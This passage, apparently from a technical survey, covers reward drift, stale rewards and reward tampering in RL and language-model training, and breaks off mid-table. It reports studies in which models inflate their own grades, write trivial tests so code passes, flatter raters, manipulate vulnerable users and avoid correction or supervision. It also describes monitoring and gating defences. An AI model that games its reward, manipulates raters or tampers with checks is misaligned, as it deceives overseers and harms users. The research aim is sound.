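zₜ = uₜ₊₁ + γuₜ₊₂ + … + γ⁴uₜ₊₅ + γ⁵V(sₜ₊₅)

where each u is a real reward and V comes from recent weights. The five rewards depend on what the old policy did. If it lost a life within those five steps, the target may be too low for a current policy that would have survived. Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, found that the benefit of using real rewards seemed to outweigh this error. The policy target doesn't have this problem, because the new search starts from the stored position and ignores the move that the old policy made.

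Schrittwieser and colleagues also measured how much the new policy targets help, training only on recorded play from 46 Atari games. The median normalised score was 169.7% when the policy learned to copy the recorded actions and 265.3% when it learned from recomputed search targets. Both versions used the same network and the same kind of value target, and both chose their moves by search. So recomputing targets can help a great deal even when the reward never changes.

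### Curiosity rewards

Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to visit unfamiliar states. A common version rewards the world model's prediction error, which is large in new situations and shrinks as the model learns. Another counts visits and gives a bonus of

β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of visits to state s. Here the drift is intended. A bonus that stayed high would keep the agent in the first interesting place it found.

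The drift still distorts value estimates. With β = 1, the bonus is 1.0 at the first visit and 0.2 at the twenty-fifth, the same two rewards as in the self-repeating state. If the buffer keeps the bonuses as first received, familiar states look too valuable. The exploration phase of *PEBBLE* stores its bonuses this way, but only until the first relabelling.

Relabelling only partly fixes the problem, because the bonus will keep falling. Suppose the agent stays in the state from the twenty-fifth visit on. Relabelling every copy with 0.2 makes the current bonus correct, but it gives a value of 20, which would be right only if the bonus stayed at 0.2. The next bonuses are 1/√26, 1/√27 and so on, and their discounted total, including the current 0.2, is only about 11.

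*Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth, 2023) proposes giving the agent the statistics that determine the bonus. For the count-based bonus, these are the visit counts, which the agent receives along with its usual observation. A state with one visit and the same state with 25 visits are then different inputs with different rewards. The reward function no longer changes, and the agent can learn that staying put will lower its future bonuses. Old bonuses in a buffer also remain correct if the buffer stores the counts with them.

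| Bonus | Statistics the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Based on visit counts | The number of visits to each state |
| Elliptical bonus (E3B), for images and other complex observations | A matrix that summarises the observations so far |
| Surprise, −log p(s), with p a normal distribution fitted to past states | The mean and variance of that distribution |

This works only if the current statistics and the next state are enough to work out the next statistics. Counts meet this condition, since each visit adds 1 to one of them. The method also makes the set of possible inputs much larger. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that neural networks handle a larger set of inputs better than a changing reward, and they report better exploration with all three kinds of bonus.

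The remedy is harder to apply to prediction error, because the statistics that determine that bonus are the weights of the predicting network, which may number in the millions. The elliptical bonus has a milder form of the problem. A network first compresses each observation, so the matrix determines the bonus completely only if that network has stopped changing.

### Reusing scores in language-model training

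Scores can also become outdated in language-model training, during repeated gradient steps on one batch or while replies wait in a queue. An outdated score does less damage here than in the self-repeating state because each reply typically gets a single score at the end, with no long sum of rewards to multiply the error. If a value network learns from an equal mix of scores of 1.0 and 0.2 for the same reply, without discounting, its estimate is off by 0.4 rather than 40. GRPO has no value network, so an outdated score affects only the updates that use it.

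Those updates can still be wrong. For example, the policy might score four of its own replies by self-certainty, then score the same replies differently after three gradient steps.

| Reply | Stored score | Stored score minus average | Current score | Current score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | +0.5 | 12.6 | +0.7 |
| B | 11.7 | +0.2 | 11.8 | −0.1 |
| C | 11.4 | −0.1 | 12.1 | +0.2 |
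| D | 10.9 | −0.6 | 11.1 | −0.8 |

The rise of 0.4 in the average doesn't matter, but training on the stored scores makes B more likely and C less likely, while training on the current scores would do the opposite. Before choosing how many steps to take on each batch, a team can re-score a few batches after the last step and count how many advantages have changed sign. If few have, reusing the scores is a reasonable way to save compute.

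The on-demand approach of Ibarz and colleagues suits replies that wait in a queue. The program can score each reply just before training on it, instead of when the policy writes it. It should use one version of the scorer for all the replies to a prompt and treat any KL penalty inside the reward separately.

The buffer experiments involved games, robots and traffic lights, so the following guidelines for language models rest mainly on the reasoning above.

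| Source of the score | When to reuse a stored score | When to recompute it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model, or frozen judge with a fixed rubric | For as long as the reply itself is recent enough to train on | Only if someone changes the model or the rubric |
| Scorer refreshed every T updates | Until the next refresh | After a refresh, for every reply in each waiting group |
| The policy's own confidence | For a few small gradient steps on one batch | Before training on a reply that has waited in a queue |
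| Majority vote among the policy's samples | For the gradient steps on that batch | Before reusing old replies, with a new vote among fresh samples |
| Win rate against the current policy | For the gradient steps on that batch | Before reusing old replies, with fresh opponents |

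## Checking whether the policy can gain by changing its own reward

Relabelling keeps stored rewards in line with the current scorer, but it doesn't stop the policy from influencing the next scorer. If a reward model learns from ratings of the policy's replies, the policy might get more reward by making the raters more generous than by writing better replies. When a majority vote sets the reward and settles on a wrong answer, the policy's outputs also change the reward, but the usual update doesn't credit the policy for that change.

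Training encourages reward drift, rather than merely allowing it, when the outputs that earn reward also supply the data or weights of a later scorer and the learning objective credits the policy for their effect on that scorer.

Suppose a team runs ten rounds of training and retrains the reward model on human ratings after each round. Honest replies score 0.6 in every round. Flattering replies score 0.5 in the first round, but they make the raters generous, so every later reward model adds 0.3 to the scores of flattering replies.

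| What the objective counts | Honest replies | Flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| The reward in the first round only | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| All ten rounds, scored by the first reward model | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| All ten rounds, each scored by its own reward model | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Only the last objective gives the policy a reason to flatter, although the replies and the raters are the same in every row.

### When the policy writes its own grade

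The policy has the most direct control over its reward when the reward is a grade it writes itself. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) had two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters complete a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still wrote a grade, but the reward was a measured score.

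On one-sentence news summaries, Llama-3.1-8B soon earned a reward of about 0.95 when it graded itself, while its measured score stayed near 0.05. When it was scored externally and didn't grade itself, its measured score was about 0.20. The model's grades exceeded its measured scores by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the reward explains only part of the inflation. On arithmetic and film review classification, the excess was close to zero or negative when the grades didn't set the reward.

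A stop-gradient doesn't help when the policy samples the grade as text, because the ordinary policy gradient still makes high grades more likely. With self-certainty, by contrast, the policy can't set the score by writing a number.

### Reward learning that an agent can rig

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while they act. In its main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer determines the child's reward function. The child can earn 10 under the banker reward function and 1 under the doctor one, because banking is easier. If the mother always says "banker" and the father always says "doctor", the child can choose its reward function by choosing whom to ask.

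Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. The child accepts a guaranteed loss to choose which reward function applies, since asking the father would give a higher reward under both functions, at 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor.

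Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule out this kind of steering to different degrees. A learning process is unriggable if

Σ P(h | π) e(h) is the same for every policy π

h is a complete history of actions and observations, and e(h) is the average of the reward functions that the process might produce after h. The condition must also hold from any point partway through a history. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes.

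In a chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards, so that it earns 1 when its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, which makes the process unriggable. The agent still swaps the rewards, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

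Armstrong and colleagues also tested the career example in a small grid, where each move reduces the reward by 0.1 and the mother stands further away than the father. The correct reward function is the one the mother would name. Before asking anyone, the ordinary agent gives each career equal weight. A second agent uses the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed default policy had gone to the mother.

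| Parents' answers | Reward the ordinary agent expects | Its correct reward | Correct reward of the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it could predict. In the second, it avoids both parents and goes straight for the banker's money, because asking would remove the half-weight it still gives to banking. In the third, where the process is unriggable, it asks the nearer parent and is often wrong.

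The second agent's method makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but it requires working out what would have happened under the default policy. A rough equivalent for language models is to train the reward model only on ratings of replies from a fixed model. The policy then can't affect the ratings, but the reward model is never trained on the new kinds of replies the policy produces, which are the main reason to retrain it. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify during a run will almost certainly be riggable.

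### Present and future reward functions

An agent that plans ahead can evaluate future states with the reward function it has now or with the one it will have when it reaches them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the two. Let Sₜ be the state at time t, Θₜ the reward function in force at that time, and k the time of the decision.

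Future reward functions: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Present reward function: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

The first sum can reward the agent for changing Θ, but the second can't because nothing the agent does after time k alters Θₖ. The agent may still have an incentive to control which reward function guides its later actions.

In a grid example, the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function wrongly favours rocks. Walking past the user corrects the mistake, and two switches let the agent change the rewards itself.

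| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By future reward functions | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| By the present one, expecting its later self to follow any new one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By the present one, as if it would guide all later actions | Leaves the switches alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row protects a faulty reward function from correction. The one in the third row has no reason to cause or prevent a correction, which makes it safer when the initial reward might be wrong.

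The design that makes the third agent safe in this way also lets it contradict itself. For example, it can push rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. The design also prevents it from preparing for corrections it could have predicted. An agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence about the intended reward can plan for corrections, but its designer must specify how the feedback relates to that reward. If this specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a correction it needs.

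The proof for the third agent assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices, and that rewards depend on states rather than on the reward function itself. A language model that scores its own replies fits the first assumption poorly, because the same weights produce both the replies and the scores. Everitt and colleagues also don't claim that the present reward function is a good one, and an agent with no reason to tamper with it can still exploit its errors.

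### What one-step updates remove

Language-model training often credits a reply only with its own score, as in the first row of the flattery table. The update then leaves out the reply's effects on later reward models. The stop-gradient removes a second kind of credit, which the policy would otherwise get for raising the scores of replies it already gives.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove in *MONA* that an agent trained on one step at a time has no incentive to control later states or rewards. They tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash on a two-step programming task, in which the model first wrote tests and then wrote code to pass them. The first step rewarded correct tests, whether or not they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so trivial code could pass them. The model trained on one step at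 a time earned less measured reward but did much better on separate, thorough tests.

An agent trained this way may not learn to plan ahead, so the method adds approval from an overseer, who estimates how useful each step will be without seeing what happened next. If approval depends on actual outcomes, the incentive to set up later rewards can return. The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as inflating a self-grade, and it may keep the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

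The overseer's quality may also limit what the agent learns. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced ideal approval with approval from a learned overseer, in a grid where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In data released with the original study, agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under ideal approval. With the best learned overseer, the agent also never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against roughly a million in the original, so the agents may have had too little training to learn either to cheat or to do the task.

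A policy can still change its reward model even if it gets no credit for doing so. It can start flattering by chance or because flattery gets a higher immediate reward, and the next reward model will then learn from the flattering outputs.

### How selection brings the incentive back

A team that compares several runs and keeps the best one adds a second optimiser, which may optimise over a longer time horizon than the updates inside each run. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause this shift is hidden if the learner does not act on it, even though doing so would improve performance.

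In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward but lowers the next round's by 1. An agent trained only on immediate reward should therefore defect, and ordinary policy-gradient agents did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains several agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each policy-gradient update still used only immediate reward, but agents that happened to cooperate had higher rewards when the program compared them.

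Even without selection, a Q-learning agent with a discount factor of zero still cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs. Its value estimate for cooperating came mostly from stretches of cooperation, which earn 0 per round, and its estimate for defecting came mostly from stretches of defection, which earn −0.5. Cooperating therefore got the higher estimate, even though the difference was due to the agent's earlier actions.

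The same thing could happen in the flattery example if a team trained two policies, each with its own regularly retrained reward model, and one happened to flatter. The flattering policy would average a reward of 0.77 per round and the honest one 0.60, so a team that compared average rewards would keep the flattering policy. Group-relative advantages don't prevent this, because they don't change the averages the team compares.

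Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners through copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next learner to arrive. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, except that small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation didn't work well in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones. With selection, the recommender's accuracy improved sooner, but it also changed users' interests more.

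### When the feedback changes people

People who give feedback can change too, and some are easier to influence than others. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on simulated users' approval and found that the models reliably learned manipulative tactics. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behave well with everyone else. An average over all users could easily hide this behavior.

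Optimising what people really want is an ambiguous goal if the system can change what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want more of them once he believed them. If the preferences Bob has at each moment determine the reward, showing him the first theory gives −100 and each later one gives 100. The running total is −100, 0 and then 100, so the system gains by influencing him from the third step on.

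Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives.

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards changes that make the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Locks in early preferences, and may still change the person |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and may still change them |
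| The person's at each moment, with no influence on them allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| The person's now, counting only the next step | Permits influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone must choose it, and it may still reward changing the person |
| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result no worse than inaction | Often permits only doing nothing |

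The first two objectives fail because the system can change the preferences used to evaluate it. Fixing the preferences in advance prevents this, but changing the person may still be the best way to satisfy those fixed preferences. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Ruling out such outcomes requires a constraint, and when a person's possible preferences conflict strongly, doing nothing may be the only action that satisfies it.

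Planning over a shorter period removes influence that takes several steps to increase reward, as with Bob, but it can also miss long-term harm, as when clickbait gains a click but loses a reader's trust. Regular retraining isn't a complete remedy either. If a system has already made Bob believe conspiracy theories, his new feedback will favor more of them, and an updated reward model will accurately learn that preference.

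### A gate on new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns the idea of judging by present rewards into a training method. The agent learns a reward model from the rewards it receives, and a gate controls which new experience enters the replay buffer.

1. If the observed reward for a new transition is close to the reward model's prediction, the transition enters the buffer without a check.
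2. Otherwise, the program trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the transition and one without it. In the grid tasks, each copy gets 5,000 updates.
3. The current reward model and value network score both resulting policies.
4. The transition enters the buffer only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well. If not, the program discards the transition and restarts the episode.

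If these scores are always within ε of the true returns, admitting a transition can make the forecast policy at most 2ε worse than the alternative. This bound applies to one comparison, so small losses could still add up over many transitions.

The two copies need enough training to diverge. When the team compared policies before and after a single update, the check was unreliable because the reward model and value network already scored the hack higher than the alternatives by the time behaviour changed.

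Training with the gate did about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks, four in grids and three with simulated robots. Opryshko and colleagues also tried removing the gate and freezing the reward model after its initial training.

| Task | Frozen reward model, no gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| Two grid tasks and all three robot tasks | Matched training on the true reward | Comparable to training on the true reward |
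| Absent Supervisor | Collapsed | Comparable |
| Tomato Watering | Fell | Comparable, but only with a simulator that tracks the true state |

Freezing was enough in five of the seven tasks. The exceptions were Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering. In Absent Supervisor, a shortcut incurs a penalty only if a supervisor is watching. The initial data always included a supervisor, and the frozen model became inaccurate when the supervisor was sometimes missing. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The comparison in this task isn't fair because only the gate had access to a simulator that the bucket didn't affect.

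The gate needs initial data without hacks. Without such data, it did no better than ordinary training in the one task where the team tested this. It also became less reliable when the environment looked different from the initial data, even when the only difference was more supervisors on screen. If the reward model already rewards bad behavior, the gate will admit more of it. Robot training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long with the gate, and forecasting thousands of updates for each suspicious reply would take far more compute with a large language model.

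### Checks for a real run

Armstrong, Everitt, Carroll and their colleagues present mainly theoretical results, with small worked examples. The evidence on selection and gating comes from toy environments and simulated robots. The language-model experiments used artificial tasks or simulated users, and none of them tested a regularly retrained reward model in a deployed product. Carroll and colleagues point to flattery by chatbots and clickbait in recommender systems as real behaviour that fits the theory, but these cases don't show that a system gained by changing its scorer. The following checks are therefore precautions, and no experiment has validated them as a set.

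- **Trace the data.** List every route from the policy's outputs to the scorer, including ratings, rubrics, comparison answers and shared weights. If there are none, the policy can exploit the scorer's errors but can't change the scorer.
- **Find out what earns credit.** Check whether a reply's reward includes later turns or later rounds, and whether the policy writes any part of its own score.
- **Check how the team selects runs.** Compare checkpoints, settings and seeds using one version of the scorer, not each run's own. Otherwise selection can favour the run with the most generous scorer.
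- **Break the link in a small test.** Train two policies and use each one's outputs to update the other's scorer. If a habit fades, the policy may have been gaining from its effect on its own scorer. If it persists, the habit may simply earn more immediately.
- **Look at the raters.** Compare ratings from people who have used the system for a long time with ratings of the same replies from newcomers, and look at small groups separately.
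- **Screen updates to the scorer.** Before accepting a batch of new labels, train the scorer and a small policy with and without it, and have people compare the two policies' replies.

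## Measuring drift and deciding when to stop

When the reward rises during training, the policy may be writing better replies, or the scorer may be giving higher scores to replies of the same quality. A team can tell these causes apart if it has saved an earlier version of the scorer and some of the policy's earlier replies.

### Splitting a rise in the reward

Take a fixed set of prompts and collect replies to them from an earlier checkpoint and from the current policy. Then run the old scorer and the new scorer on both sets of replies. Suppose the average scores are:

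| | Old scorer | New scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's replies | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| New policy's replies | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The training log shows only the rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The old replies haven't changed, so the increase in their score from 0.50 to 0.62 is scorer drift. The new replies score 0.08 higher than the old ones with either scorer. Scorer drift therefore accounts for 0.12 of the reported 0.20 rise, and the change in the policy accounts for the other 0.08. That 0.08 may not be a real improvement, because both scorers could share a flaw, such as scoring long replies too highly.

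The two parts don't always add up to the reported rise. If the bottom-right score were 0.76, the reported rise would be 0.26. Scorer drift would be 0.12 on the old replies but 0.18 on the new ones, and the policy change would be 0.08 with the old scorer but 0.14 with the new one. Adding 0.12 and 0.08 leaves 0.06 of the rise unaccounted for, because the change of scorer raises scores more on the new replies than on the old ones. The new scorer may detect improvements that the old one missed, or it may have learned the policy's habits. The scores alone don't show which, so people should compare a sample of the replies that gained most from the change of scorer. A team can summarise the result by averaging the two estimates of each part (0.15 for the scorer and 0.11 for the policy), but it should report the 0.06 as well.

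A small remainder may just be noise. If the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, its average over 500 prompts has a standard error of 0.013. An average of 0.06 is then well outside the noise, but an average of 0.02 could still be noise.

The old scorer includes everything that determined the old scores, such as the rubric, the judge's instructions and any comparison answers. If the reward is a win rate, the team has to save the old opponents' replies. The table can then show progress that the reward curve doesn't show, such as a new policy beating the old one 60% of the time.

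| | Old opponents | New opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy's replies | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| New policy's replies | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The reported reward stays at 0.50 because a policy change of +0.10 cancels a scorer drift of −0.10.

### Checking the ranking on fixed answers

Average scores don't show whether the scorer still ranks answers in the same order. To check this, a team can save several answers to each prompt, score them with each version of the scorer, and compute Kendall's τ between the resulting rankings, the measure that Lu and colleagues used to reward rankings. In the earlier example with scores of 9, 6, 5 and 2, adding 3 to every score leaves τ at 1, while swapping the middle two answers lowers it to 0.67.

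The team should compute τ within each prompt and then average the results. Pooling all the answers can hide a serious change, because answers to easy prompts may outscore answers to hard ones however the rankings within each prompt change. For example, take 100 prompts with two answers each, where the scores for different prompts don't overlap. If a scorer reverses the two answers to every prompt but keeps the prompts in the same order, the pooled τ is still 0.99, while the average within prompts is −1.

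Kendall's τ doesn't detect changes in the gaps between scores, but these changes can move an answer from above the group average to below it. Counting the advantages that change sign detects those cases.

Group normalisation hides changes in the scale of the scores. If a scorer starts doubling every score, the advantages stay the same, so a log that contains only advantages does not show the change. The doubling still affects anything that uses the raw scores, such as a pass mark or a comparison between checkpoints, so logs should include the mean and spread of the raw scores.

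### Detecting a change in an outside judge

When the judge is a commercial model accessed through an interface, its vendor may change it without notice, and the team may have no old copy to run. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of "anchor" answers that have human labels. Changes in the product can't affect these answers, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels shifts, the judge must have changed.

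The test works like a series of bets that the gap has moved. The stake starts at 1. Each new anchor score multiplies it by a factor above 1 if the gap has moved in the predicted direction and below 1 if it has moved the other way. When nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore look at the result after every score without increasing the risk of a false alarm beyond 5%. (Li raises the threshold to allow for several criteria and both directions.)

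When Li repeated a standard 5% test after every new score, it gave a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. The betting test detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. With a stricter scoring prompt, it correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 when Li repeated the experiment on summaries.

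The test tracks the average gap, so it could miss a judge that now scores half the anchors higher and the other half lower by the same amount. Checking the ranking on the same anchors would catch this.

### A rising reward with falling accuracy

A majority-vote reward can keep rising after accuracy begins to fall. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with this reward on the DAPO problems, with 64 problems per update and eight replies per problem. At first, accuracy on three competition tests matched or exceeded that of a policy trained on the correct answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, as in the collapse that Shafayat et al. saw.

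Four rewards based on the policy's confidence were also tested, and they failed in different ways. One pass through the data takes about 270 updates.

| Reward | What happened during one pass |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline, no collapse |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse |
| Probability of the whole reply | Replies became too short |
| Average log-probability per token | Replies filled up with repeated text |
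| Low token entropy | Replies filled up with repeated text |

Zhao and colleagues saw the same two problems with length. Reply length is therefore a useful early warning, but a team has to watch for both increases and decreases.

For each reward, He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the number of replies, the KL penalty and the number of problems in each gradient step. With the majority-vote reward, training collapsed within 20 updates when each step used one problem, and was most stable when one step used all 64. With smaller steps, the policy changed many times before it had used all the rewards from a batch. Sampling more replies per problem made the majority signal stronger and collapse faster: training collapsed within 180 updates with 32 replies and within 220 with 16. A KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 updates. Even with the most stable settings, training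 collapsed after roughly 1,000 updates.

He et al. conclude that all rewards of this kind eventually fail, however carefully developers tune them. The evidence is weaker for self-certainty than for the other rewards. Self-certainty didn't collapse during one pass under any of the settings for replies or step size, though accuracy improved little. The figure of 1,000 updates also isn't broken down by reward.

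These results narrow the earlier claim that recomputed confidence rewards are stable. Training on self-certainty got through one pass without collapsing, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. That supports using self-certainty for a short run, but it doesn't support the idea that recomputing the reward prevents collapse, because the current policy also recomputed the other three confidence rewards, and training on each of them collapsed before one pass was complete.

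### Why small training sets were safer

In the majority-vote runs mentioned earlier, He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more problems but not with 128 or fewer. Each run lasted 600 updates, and the difference between 32 and 512 problems held across three seeds. By the end, the policy trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.057, about half that of the policy trained on 512.

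Correct labels don't explain the stability. In another run, the team chose 32 problems for which nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The policy converged on those wrong answers, but its accuracy on two separate tests still rose slightly. Training on these problems probably also made the policy favor its most likely answers more strongly on other problems, where those answers were correct.

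*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) gives further evidence that carry-over between problems causes collapse. In a label-free training experiment, removing a direction of change shared across problems prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. But in the full network, correcting an imbalance in the overall mix of answers only moved the instability to another shared direction. A team should therefore track how often the policy gives its most common answer across all prompts, which would reveal a policy that answers 1 to everything, though a normal mix of answers doesn't rule out other forms of collapse.

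### Using the time to collapse as a forecast

He et al. also used collapse to predict which base models would benefit from training on correct answers. Their Model Collapse Step is the update at which "reward accuracy" falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Reward accuracy is the share of replies for which the majority vote gives the same reward as the correct answer would.

A drop in reward accuracy can mean that the policy has become more uniform rather than less accurate. Suppose that three of eight replies give the wrong answer 12 and the other five each give a different wrong answer. The majority vote wrongly rewards the three replies and rightly gives the other five nothing, so reward accuracy is 62.5%. If all eight replies later give 12, reward accuracy falls to zero, although the policy is no less accurate than before. A value below 1%, however, means that the majority answer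 is wrong on almost every problem.

The next table compares the collapse step with the gain in accuracy on a 2024 competition test after one pass of training on correct answers.

| Base model | Collapse step | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.67 |
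| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.08 |

Across seven models from three families, those that took longer to collapse gained more, with one tie. A common alternative predictor, the improvement in accuracy when the untrained model gets 256 attempts instead of one, ranks 17 of the 20 untied pairs correctly. The collapse step is the better predictor here, but the sample is too small to show that the difference is reliable.

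Measuring collapse in all seven models, with settings that speed it up, took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them on correct answers. Computing reward accuracy requires the correct answers, although the paper describes the method as label-free. A team without those answers would need a substitute, such as the update at which all the replies agree for most problems, but nobody has shown that this predicts equally well.

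### Letting a hidden judge decide

In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied robots and driving systems that train on their own experience in rounds. After each round, a judge inside the training loop normally decides whether the new policy replaces the old one. Their framework, SealedLoop, gives that decision to a judge whose test conditions, parameters and schedule are hidden from the training process.

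The hidden judge scores both policies on one test condition at a time, and after each one the program updates an interval for the average difference between their scores. It accepts the new policy if the whole interval is above zero and rejects it if the whole interval is below zero. If the evaluation budget runs out before either happens, it keeps the old policy. The interval comes from a betting method like Li's, so at the study's 5% level, the chance of accepting a policy that is no better is at most 5% in each round, however often the program checks.

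The difference between the gain that the loop reports and the gain that the hidden judge measures has two parts:

reported gain − hidden gain = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error is the reported gain minus the true gain on the loop's own data. The transfer gap is that true gain minus the gain on the hidden conditions. The same version of the loop's judge scores both policies, so scorer drift between rounds doesn't affect either measure.

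In the driving experiments, the loop's judge was a critic trained to predict a rule-based driving score between 0 and 1. The hidden judge used the true score in Boston, a city absent from the training data. In the first round, a critic refreshed on its own labels overstated the gain by 0.095, of which 0.070 was judge error and about 0.025 was the transfer gap. With true labels, the overstatement was 0.045. All three runs that refreshed the critic on its own labels kept one worse policy each, while the runs that used true labels kept none.

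Judge error was the main problem in the robot experiments, where a classifier decided from camera images whether a robot arm had put an object in a basket. In one round, it accepted 65 of the new policy's 196 failures. In the examples shown, the gripper was still holding the object at the edge of the basket. A copy of the classifier frozen before training also gave these failures high scores, so refreshing didn't create the error. Refreshing did add errors in three other rounds, where the latest training episodes contained no failures and the updated classifier accepted failures that the frozen copy rejected. So a refresh can leave an old error in place or add a new one, depending on the examples it uses.

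In the driving experiments, even a perfect judge would not have been enough if it scored only the loop's own data. Policies that started from a released checkpoint gained about 0.05 on the loop's evaluation frames but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. Even with true scores on the loop's own frames, the same test would have kept 8 of these 15 policies. About 70% of the drop also appeared on unseen drives in the training cities, so the move to Boston wasn't the main cause. The equivalent precaution for language models is to test on prompts the team hasn't used for training or tuning.

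On pairs of driving policies with known hidden gains, the sequential test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. But its caution can also lead it to reject real improvements. In a separate loop that did improve, the driving score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 when the program used the hidden judge to decide which changes to keep, and to 0.649 when it used the critic. The score reached 0.689 when the program used the true scores on the loop's own frames, because those gains transferred. The hidden pool can reliably detect a gain of about 0.03, and many later improvements were smaller than that, so the program rolled them back.

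These experiments had exact measures of driving score and success. A language-model team usually has to use correct answers or human judgments, which cost more and contain some errors. Even so, a hidden set of a few hundred prompts would be a much stronger test than the guard in Fan and colleagues' audio experiment, which compared two critics on eight training questions.

### Correcting the reward during a run

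A training program can adjust the reward when it detects a problem, instead of waiting for the end of a round. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* does this with a frozen preference model that compares replies on three learned dimensions. These have no fixed names, but they roughly separate qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

At each step, the program measures how much the replies to a prompt vary on each dimension and converts the three variances into shares, α, that add up to 1. Its measure of drift is the KL divergence from the starting shares:

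D(t) = Σ αₗ(t) log( αₗ(t) / αₗ(0) )

If each dimension starts with a third of the variance and the shares become 65%, 20% and 15%, D is 0.21. This is just above the default threshold of 0.2, so the controller reduces the weight of the first dimension from 1 to 0.61 and raises the other two to 1.11 and 1.28. It also multiplies the KL penalty by 1.5, up to a limit. Both adjustments fade once D falls below the threshold.

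The variances have to come from the raw scores. After normalisation, every dimension has the same variance, so the shares would stay at one third and D would always be zero.

The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for reply length, over five passes through the training data.

| Preference model | Controller | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
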